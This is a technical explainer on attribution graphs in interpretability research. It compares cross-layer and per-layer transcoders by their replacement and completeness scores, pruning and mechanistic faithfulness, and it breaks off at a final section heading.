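Even an accurate label describes only when a latent fires, not whether it contributed to anything the model wrote. Ameisen and colleagues address that question for one prompt at a time by drawing an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents that fired, the dictionary's errors and the most likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node adds directly to another. A dictionary suits this work if most of the influence on the output runs through latents, which a researcher can label, rather than through errors. By that standard, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do better than per-layer ones. But a dictionary can also score higher because more latents are active or because paths are shorter, so a higher score doesn't always mean that it imitates the MLPs better.

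### A substitute model for one prompt

With a transcoder for every MLP, a researcher can run the whole language model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. At each layer, the latents take the residual stream as input and their summed output replaces the MLP's output, while attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the *replacement model*. Its errors build up across layers, because a wrong output at layer 3 changes the input to the latents at layer 4, and the dictionary wasn't trained on such inputs.

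"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" reports results for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million latents, trained on a small 18-layer language model. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model chose the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's on half of these prompts. On the other half, a graph of the replacement model would explain a token that was not the original's top choice.

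To avoid this, they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP, the attention patterns and the scales that layer normalisation applied.
2. They swap each MLP for the dictionary's latents.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and scales at the recorded values, so that neither reacts to what the latents write.
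4. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the dictionary's output. This difference becomes an error node.

The fourth step makes the model match the original exactly on that prompt. Suppose the first MLP writes 10 along some direction and the dictionary writes 7. The error node adds the missing 3, so the next layer's latents receive the same input as in the original model. Error nodes correct every later layer in the same way, up to the output.

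Error nodes make the output exact for any dictionary, however bad, so exactness is no sign of quality. If a dictionary's latents never fired, the error nodes would supply everything the MLPs wrote. The exact match also ends as soon as a researcher changes something, because the error node keeps adding 3 even where the dictionary's true error would be different.

### How much one latent adds to another

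After the freezing, everything between one latent's output and another's input is linear. The contribution is again an activation times a weight, as in tracing through a single MLP, but a CLT latent writes at several layers, so its weight is a sum. For a source latent $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target latent $t$ that reads at layer $\ell_t$,

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\, e_t$$

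Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ maps that vector to its contribution at the target's layer and token, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out the MLPs in between because latents and error nodes already represent their outputs.

Suppose the source reads at layer 2 and has an activation of 3. Per unit of activation, its write at layer 2 adds 0.4 to the target's input and its write at layer 3 adds 0.3. It also writes at layer 4, but that write adds nothing because the target reads just before that layer's MLP. The edge is 3 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 2.1.

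A per-layer latent has only one decoder direction. In the example, a per-layer latent that wrote the same thing at layer 2 would have an edge of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and another latent at layer 3 would have to supply anything added at that layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses per-layer latents, the simpler form, to trace how Gemma 3 4B combines images and text.

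The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic, a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal latents.

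### The replacement and completeness scores

To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues need the influence of each node along every path to the output, including paths with many steps. They first take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. In the notation of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, who write out both scores in full, this gives a matrix $\hat{A}$ with one row for each receiving node:

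$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u\to v}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{u'\to v}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A}+\hat{A}^2+\hat{A}^3+\dots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1}-I$$

$\hat{A}$ covers paths with one edge, $\hat{A}^2$ covers paths with two, and so on, so $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on the output $t$. The output is a *logit*, the score from which the model computes a token's probability. Every path starts either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, so the influence from these two sources adds up to 1. The *replacement score* is the part that starts at a token:

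$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and latents. The score averages $f_v$ over the latents and the output, weighting each latent by its influence on the output and giving the output itself a weight of 1:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}, \qquad w_v = B_{t,v}, \quad w_t = 1$$

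Take a graph with four nodes: a token, an error node, a latent and the output.

| Edge | Size | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token to latent | 6 | 0.75 |
| Error to latent | 2 | 0.25 |
| Latent to output | 4 | 0.80 |
| Error to output | 1 | 0.20 |

Only one path leads from the token to the output, so the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.6. The other 0.4 starts at the error node, half of it going straight to the output and half passing through the latent. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.80, while the latent has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.75:

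$$\frac{1\times 0.80 + 0.8\times 0.75}{1+0.8} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78$$

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. If every node receives 80% of its input from tokens and latents, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score, however, is 0.8² = 0.64 if all paths have two edges and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if they have four. A dictionary can therefore raise its replacement score by shortening paths, without reconstructing any layer better.

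Because both scores use absolute values, having more active latents can raise them even when the reconstruction is no better. Suppose a latent's true input is 10, with 7 coming from one earlier latent and 3 from the error node. The error's share is 30%. If a second dictionary has two active latents in place of the earlier one, contributing 9 and −2, they still add up to 7 and the error is still 3. But the absolute values now total 14, so the error's share falls to 21%.

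Neither score measures what a graph leaves out by freezing attention. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has edges from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, in which attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Since frozen attention counts as neither a node nor an error, such a graph could score close to 1 and still miss the main part of the computation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers a version for Qwen3-1.7B with extra nodes for attention. The OpenMOSS group developed this version to make that step traceable.

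### Pruning and sparse connectivity

About a hundred latents are active on each token in these experiments, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rank nodes by influence on the output and keep the strongest, up to 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

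Pruning can also make a graph look cleaner than it is. In the four-node example, the latent, the token and the error node have influences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two account for 78% of the total, so the 80% limit removes the error node. The reader would then see a tidy chain from token to latent to output, although 40% of the influence began as error. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count everything removed as error, which corrects for this. Their figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym, show how much each cut costs:

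| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph's score is hard to interpret without the graph's size. L0 does not give the size, because it counts active latents, not the connections between them. Suppose ten latents are active at one layer and ten at a later one. The graph has ten edges if each later latent draws on one earlier latent, and a hundred if each draws on all ten. L0 is the same in both cases, but a person could easily check only the ten-edge graph. Sparse connectivity is therefore a separate criterion for circuit tracing, with no equivalent in feature discovery.

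Pruning also affects which L0 to choose. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published a joint replication of attribution graph work on small open models. They found that the best way to reach a graph of a given size was to combine a stronger sparsity penalty in training with harder pruning afterwards, rather than rely on either alone. They estimate that a dictionary should have about five to ten times as many active latents in training as the researcher wants in the final graph, with pruning removing the rest. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest L0 would therefore probably produce a worse graph.

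A sparse graph for one prompt may still be part of a complicated explanation across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. Each graph might be simple because its latents cover only a narrow range of cases, as in the feature splitting described for SAEs. To deal with this, the researchers group related latents by hand, which is laborious and makes it harder to see whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

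The fixed connections between latents were the main reason to prefer transcoders for claims about many inputs, but they are not sparse either, because every latent that writes to the residual stream has some dot product with every later encoder. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one in a million positive connections by strength, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together, so those connections had no visible effect on text.

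To filter out these connections, they weight every connection by how strongly its two latents fire together. This made the list of inputs to a latent for naming games much easier to interpret. But the result depends on the text used for the weighting, so it is no longer a fixed property of the dictionary. The filter also discards some connections that matter. If one latent always silences another, the two never fire together, so the weight of their connection is zero. Restricting the analysis to one kind of prompt worked better. Among latents active on two-digit additions, most connections made sense, such as one from a latent for "6 + 9" to a latent for answers ending in 5.

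### Why cross-layer transcoders score higher

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with 10 million latents to per-layer transcoders with the same total, both on the 18-layer model. For averages over 260 prompts, they report that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest methodological improvement in the two graph scores. Adding latents also helped, with diminishing returns. They give exact figures for individual prompts that they chose as illustrations:

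| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy between capital cities |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 | A sentence from a patent document |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same sentence |

Completeness is almost equal in the two graphs, so both explain a typical step about equally well on this prompt. The large gap in the replacement score probably comes from the number of steps. If every node received 80% of its input from tokens and latents, a path of 2.3 steps would give a replacement score of about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60. With 78% and 3.7 steps, the score would be about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both are close to the measured values. This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs mix paths of many lengths.

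Paths are shorter in cross-layer graphs because one CLT latent can replace a chain of per-layer latents. Many models amplify the same information at layer after layer so that it keeps up with the growing size of the residual stream, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents. In the cross-layer graph, latents at layer 1 replace this path because they can write to every later layer.

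The shorter path is easier to read, and a latent missing from the dictionary is less likely to break it. But Ameisen and colleagues saw latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in the per-layer graph, an interaction the cross-layer graph does not show. Only interventions on the original model can show whether it does this too. If it does, the CLT has gained some of its score by leaving out a real process.

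The CLT's other advantages do not depend on path length. It had a lower reconstruction error than the per-layer transcoders at a given L0, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original more often. Its latents also did better on both of the automated label scores that Ameisen and colleagues computed. The model's own neurons, with weakly active ones ignored, did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. In this model the CLT led on both labels and graph scores, whereas in the comparison of plain transcoders with SAEs, the design with better labels had the larger loss increase.

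### What the extra decoders cost

Matching the number of latents favours the CLT, because each of its latents has more weights. A per-layer latent has one encoder and one decoder direction. In a 12-layer model, a CLT latent has one encoder direction and between one and 12 decoder directions (6.5 on average), so it has almost four times as many weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare the two at equal training compute. The CLT's lead then shrinks, and it does better on some metrics and about equally well on others.

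The joint replication controlled for size in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, by giving the per-layer transcoders four times as many latents per layer. CLTs still generally had the higher replacement score on 260 prompts when no more than a few hundred latents were active per token, but the researchers describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse". This result is a better guide for someone with a fixed budget than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37, which was measured on one prompt with a CLT that had many more weights than the per-layer transcoders.

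The all-layer crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained in 2024 had a similar trade-off. It had lower loss than separate SAEs with the same number of latents, but needed about twice their training compute at large budgets. A causal version, the kind suited to tracing, needed three to four times as many latents to match the original crosscoder, and its compute requirements fell between those of the original and the SAEs.

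The compute needed to train a CLT is a practical obstacle for large models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, and that one with 5 million latents would take about 3,800 hours for the 9B version. They expect that per-layer transcoders, and even neurons, can still produce useful graphs.

### Better reconstruction without a better graph

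On GPT-2, the joint replication found that adding a skip connection to a transcoder lowered reconstruction error at a given L0, but also generally lowered the replacement score, except when very few latents were active. Skip transcoders had seemed able to achieve the same result as a CLT with fewer resources, because the linear paths of later layers can carry forward what a latent writes at one layer, much as a CLT latent writes to later layers directly. The researchers suspect that these paths also carry forward errors from earlier layers. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, skip connections gave some advantage, though less than a CLT did.

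This qualifies Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose's case for skip transcoders, since their results hold for one MLP at a time. In a graph that crosses every layer, an improvement due to the linear path does not increase the latents' share of the output.

The replication also trained the transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would predict the same tokens as the original. This brought its predictions closer to the original's but did not improve the replacement score. Output agreement and how well the graph is explained therefore need to be measured separately.

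Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried training CLTs directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy. Their open-source training library, *CLT-Forge*, therefore optimises reconstruction error as a proxy, as others do. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B leave roughly 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained and reach replacement scores of about 0.8.

### When the worst reconstruction comes second

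Zhuo and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch between reconstruction and graph scores when they trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model. The four differ in how they decide which latents are active:

- **JumpReLU** relies on a penalty in training that pushes the total towards 360 active latents per token.
- **Per-Layer TopK** keeps the ten strongest latents at each of the 36 layers.
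- **Cross-Layer TopK**, their own design, keeps the 360 strongest latents on each token, wherever they are.
- **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** shares one allowance among all the tokens of a training batch, then switches to fixed thresholds when in use.

Despite its name, Per-Layer TopK is a cross-layer transcoder like the others, so this experiment does not test per-layer transcoders. All four have 32,768 latents per layer and were trained on 3.2 billion tokens. The graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

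| Design | L0 | FVU (%) | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but ranks second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents. The penalty weakened as L0 approached the target, so L0 stalled at 452, 26% above the other designs' allowance. Each layer has one error node per token regardless of the dictionary, so additional latents create more paths around it. They can lower the error's share of a node's input without lowering the error itself, as in the earlier example with contributions of 9 and −2.

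L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has fewer active latents and a higher FVU than Per-Layer TopK, so it should have scored lower if only L0 and FVU mattered, but their replacement scores are within 0.001 of each other. Like JumpReLU and Cross-Layer TopK, Cross-Layer BatchTopK can use more latents at some layers than at others.

Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With ten latents at every layer, the FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK allocated its latents accordingly, using more than 14 at layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, at layer 36. It reconstructed 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK did, and the last nine worse. Overall FVU weights every layer equally, so these gains and losses largely cancelled and it improved by only 0.57 points. The replacement score, which weights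 each error by its influence on the output, rose by 0.040.

The comparison of these two designs is the most reliable in the table, because they have the same L0, number of latents and training settings. It supports the claim that allocating latents across layers improves the graph. However, Zhuo and colleagues give no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much the difference of 0.040 would vary with other prompts or another training run.

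JumpReLU's ranking is less certain. The reconstruction comparison can be roughly corrected for L0, because Zhuo and colleagues found that the FVU of Cross-Layer TopK falls in proportion to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active latents per layer. With JumpReLU's 452 active latents, Cross-Layer TopK would have an FVU of about 26.3%, almost six percentage points below JumpReLU's. They fitted no such curve for the replacement score, so these results don't show where JumpReLU would have ranked on that metric with 360 active latents.

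It may also have been a weak example of its kind, since 41% of its latents had stopped firing, compared with about 3% in the TopK designs. The joint replication reported that JumpReLU worked best for CLTs on GPT-2 but needed more tuning than TopK. The replication also used a different sparsity penalty, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Matching the graphs as well as the dictionaries

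A fair comparison of two CLTs has to use the same model, prompts and output tokens, and dictionaries of the same size or training compute. It also has to match the L0 measured when the dictionaries are in use, since two of Zhuo and colleagues' four designs missed their L0 target. The surest way is to train each design at several levels of sparsity and plot the replacement score against L0, as the joint replication did. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the conclusion doesn't depend on the L0 that a sparsity penalty happened to produce.

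Replacement scores from different papers can't be compared, even when the FVUs are similar. The best CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has an FVU of 27% and a replacement score of 0.617, whereas Draye and colleagues report a score of about 0.8 at a similar FVU. Their models have 12 and 16 layers, while Qwen3-8B-Base has 36, and longer paths give errors more chances to enter. The prompts and the numbers of active latents also differ.

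Matching L0 is not enough to compare a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) fairly with a per-layer transcoder, because the CLT can also use latents from earlier layers to reconstruct each layer's output. Suppose both have ten active latents at each of 36 layers, for a total L0 of 360. The per-layer transcoder reconstructs the output of layer 20 from ten latents, while the CLT can use all 200 that are active up to that point, so it has many more connections available. For circuit tracing, it would be fairer to prune both graphs to the same number of nodes and edges, count everything removed as error, and then compare replacement scores, because the pruned graph is the one a researcher has to read.

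## Whether a good graph score means the right mechanism

Replacement and completeness scores measure how much of the influence on an output passes through latents, but not whether the latents interact in the same steps as the model's own parts. Ameisen and colleagues call that agreement *mechanistic faithfulness*, and judge it by whether the substitute model responds to perturbations as the original does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) discourages such faithfulness. A CLT can represent a two-step computation as a single step, and they think the usual sparsity penalties encourage this. If they are right, part of the CLTs' lead in graph scores comes from leaving out steps.

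### Why training could favour skipped steps

The training loss of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) rewards predicting MLP outputs accurately with few active latents, but it doesn't reward using the model's intermediate results. A CLT can bypass those results because a latent at the first layer may write to the MLP outputs of every later layer. The CLT's early latents amount to one very wide layer, which can approximate many computations that a deep network carries out in several steps.

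A sparsity penalty may not discourage shallow approximations, even though they usually need many more units. Lange and colleagues argue that some latents have to fire at the first layer anyway, to reconstruct that layer's output, and that giving them extra decoder directions adds almost nothing to the penalty. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the number of layers each one writes to. The usual JumpReLU penalty treats a latent's decoder directions as one long vector, so a latent that writes to four layers with length 1 in each counts as √4 = 2, while four latents that each write to one layer with length 1 count as 4 in total.

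When a shortcut reconstructs the outputs as well as the layered version does and has a lower sparsity penalty, training should favor the shortcut. A shortcut may still need many additional early latents, so how often this happens in a real model has to be measured.

A latent that writes to many layers is a fair summary of them if they only amplify the same feature. It becomes a shortcut when a later layer reads a feature that an earlier layer computed and turns it into a different one.

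### A two-step circuit that a CLT shows as one step

To get a case with a known answer, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

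$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

With inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ and $i$ both drop to 0. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the intermediate results are unambiguous.

A CLT and per-layer transcoders trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. The CLT, which had about two active latents per input, never used a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others detected matching pairs and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

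A simplified count shows how such a lookup table can be sparser than the real circuit. Suppose a dictionary has one first-layer latent for each of the 12 inputs, out of 16, on which any neuron fires. It would average 0.75 active latents per input. Latents that copied the five neurons would average 1.25, because one would be active on eight inputs and three on four inputs. However, the lookup table needs 12 latents, while copying the real circuit takes only five.

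A lookup table grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty binary inputs have more than a million combinations, too many for an ordinary dictionary to store. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in realistic settings and that a CLT might then have to learn the intermediate steps. The toy model shows that perfect reconstruction can hide a skipped step, but it doesn't show how common this is.

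### The evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same bias in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active latents across layers, although their layers were also trained jointly.

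The pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base is less extreme. Zhuo and colleagues found that their CLT used 13.8 latents at layer 3, more than the low reconstruction error there would suggest, and they cite Lange and colleagues' explanation. But the number peaked at layer 16, both in this CLT and in the JumpReLU version, which does not look like a general collapse into the first layers.

Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B and added up the positive direct contributions to the most likely next token. Nearly all of the CLT's contributions came from latents in the first two layers, while those of the per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth. This is weaker evidence that the CLT has the wrong mechanism than it seems, because an early CLT latent's contribution includes everything it writes to later layers, so harmless reinforcement of one feature would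 produce the same pattern. The two dictionaries also came from different groups with different training recipes.

Their most informative case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains late latents for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce the prediction. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, so they are not specific to the licence. Steering them negatively changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

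The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb latents. Its important late latents connect mainly to first- and second-layer latents that identify tokens or fire almost everywhere. A researcher would conclude from the CLT that the model has memorised the text, and from the per-layer transcoders that it relies heavily on general grammar. Lange and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which is correct, since the per-layer transcoders might have introduced intermediate structure that the model doesn't have. The steering result favours their reading because it shows that the original model responds to the direction the CLT leaves out, but it doesn't establish how much the normal prediction depends on that direction. One reader of the post objected that the CLT might have missed a latent only in this case, and a single example can't show whether such omissions are systematic.

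### Why the graph scores miss a skipped step

In the toy model, both dictionaries reconstruct everything, so neither graph has error nodes. All influence runs from the inputs through latents, and both graphs score 1 on replacement and completeness. When a dictionary is imperfect, skipping a step can even raise the replacement score by shortening the path.

A dictionary can also match the model more closely and still get a lower graph score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* builds attribution graphs from the model's own neurons, keeping only the strongest on each token. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those from TopK transcoders. Yet in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) at least as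 well as a Gemma Scope transcoder did. Agreement on derivatives is better evidence about mechanism than a high graph score.

Another reader suggested running the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table should give wrong answers. For example, if each latent in the 12-latent table above fires only when its match with the input exceeds 3 out of a possible 4, then none fires on (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5), where the best match is exactly 3. The table therefore gives $e=0$, while the network gives $e=1$.

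Unusual inputs can therefore show that a proposed mechanism is wrong, but agreement on them doesn't prove it is right. As Lange replied, two models might multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every problem. The reader cared about faithfulness only where it affects predictions on new inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting a model's outputs, but too weak to support a claim that the model used a particular method to reach an answer.

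### Where a perturbation has to be made

Perturbing the original model can expose a skipped step, but only if the perturbation is made in the right place. Take the toy network with inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) and delete $e$ from the residual stream between the two layers:

| | Route to the answer | Value of $i$ without $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Inputs to $e$ and $g$, then to $i$ | 0 |
| Graph from per-layer transcoders | Inputs to $e$ and $g$, then to $i$ | 0 |
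| Graph from the CLT | Inputs straight to $i$ | 1 |

Deleting the intermediate value distinguishes the two graphs, but changing an input would not, because flipping $b$ makes $i$ zero in all three cases. Lange and colleagues therefore recommend stopping the first layer's result from reaching the second. The behaviour should survive if both layers only reinforce one feature, and fail if the second layer depends on that result.

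This is harder to do in a language model. A CLT that skipped a step has no latent for it, so the researcher has to find that step's direction with another tool, such as per-layer transcoders or neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing a latent's activation, calculating the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers, and holding those outputs fixed while the original model runs on from there. They keep attention patterns frozen. They point out that direct edges are then almost certain to hold, because fixed linear paths connect one latent's decoder to the other's encoder. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A automatically lowers B, so only the later effect on C tests the graph.

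Where the intervention stops matters when the CLT skips a step. Suppose the model goes from A to B to C, but the CLT shows A acting on C directly. If the researcher holds the MLP outputs fixed all the way up to C, the intervention itself writes the predicted change to C, so the false edge passes the test. If the intervention stops before B acts, the original model computes the remaining steps, and the result can differ from the graph's prediction.

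### How well graphs predict perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. A latent's total influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge or its activation did, so the graphs are useful for deciding which latents matter. But the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, and a rank correlation can be high even when the sizes are wrong.

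Their case studies are a similarly coarse check. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but the output was 91. In many experiments they had to push latents to negative values to change the output, and they generally chose the layer range with the largest effect.

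A stricter test is to perturb the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compare how their residual streams change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They diverged further over later layers, especially in magnitude. A graph that predicts effects on the next layer reasonably well may therefore predict effects ten layers away poorly.

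CLTs with larger dictionaries had better reconstruction and graph scores, but the largest showed signs of slightly worse agreement under perturbation. Choosing the CLT with the best replacement score could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one.

The same experiment gives little support to either side in the dispute over CLTs. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster after that. If CLTs skip many important steps, one might expect them to do clearly worse here. However, an average over the residual stream could easily hide the loss of one intermediate step that is crucial to a researcher's explanation of a behaviour.

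### A claim about planning that could fail

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show how to turn a graph into a claim that experiments can refute. They ask whether a language model plans a later word before writing it. A researcher could read the later word off the activations of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model plans nothing. Earlier studies often took such a reading as evidence of planning.

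They set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. This still isn't backward planning, because the model would have written "is" even without representing "Austin".

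Their main example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. They used per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the 14-billion model, the graph runs from latents for "accountant" (the planning latents) through latents that promote "a" or "an" to the word "an". Setting the planning latents to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. On examples that models had got wrong, multiplying the planning latents by five made "an" much more likely. Boosting random latents did not help.

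These results alone would also fit a simpler account in which the "accountant" latents promote "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention with all other latents frozen, leaving only direct effects. The effects became much weaker, which supports the intermediate step in the graph. A CLT might absorb this kind of step into an early latent, and the graph would then look like a plain association between financial records and "an".

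The conditions also produced a negative result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for the original rhyme and boosted those for a new one while the models completed rhyming couplets. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the latents met the forward condition. But the lines written under this steering were no more likely to lead to the new rhyme than the original lines were. The models chose a rhyme early but did not build the line towards it, which could not have been discovered from a graph with labelled rhyme latents and a high replacement score.

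CLTs do not always hide such steps. Earlier work at Anthropic, from which Hanna and Ameisen took their definition, applied CLTs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found latents for the planned word "rabbit" that shaped the line leading up to it. The bias that Lange and colleagues describe is therefore a reason to check CLT graphs, but not to discard them all.

### Whether per-layer transcoders avoid the problem

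A per-layer transcoder cannot skip a layer, because it must compute an MLP's output from that MLP's input, but it can still use a different mechanism from the MLP's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives an example with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. The training data often repeats one point, $p$, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The layer handles each of the three numbers separately, but the transcoder learns an extra latent that activates for $p$ as a whole, because training penalises one active latent less than three.

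Suppose this latent's activation is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and it writes that activation to all three places. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (1.1, 1, 1) it gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), whereas the real layer changes only the first number. Olah found that a training penalty on differences between the two Jacobians largely removed the false latent. He doesn't recommend matching them exactly in real models, because superposition probably adds derivatives that shouldn't be copied.

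Trained transcoders show signs of the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that the latents that match the MLP's Jacobian well mostly copy individual neurons. These neuron-copying latents account for more than half of all activations in late layers but are much rarer in early layers. The others match less well and vary more between training runs. Some of that mismatch may be the harmless kind Olah expects, but it is still a reason not to assume the per-layer graph is right whenever the two graphs disagree.

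Even so, per-layer transcoders face a tighter constraint. Olah compares it to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which leaves little room for different algorithms. A CLT must also match every MLP output, but it doesn't have to compute later outputs from earlier ones, which is how the toy CLT matched both layers exactly and still got the route wrong.

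Olah's example also bears on the licence case, because training on repeated text favours latents that memorise it in either kind of dictionary. A per-layer graph that shows general grammar at work on a famous licence does so despite that pressure, which makes the per-layer account somewhat more plausible. Testing the account still requires breaking the hand-off in the model.

### What this means for the ranking

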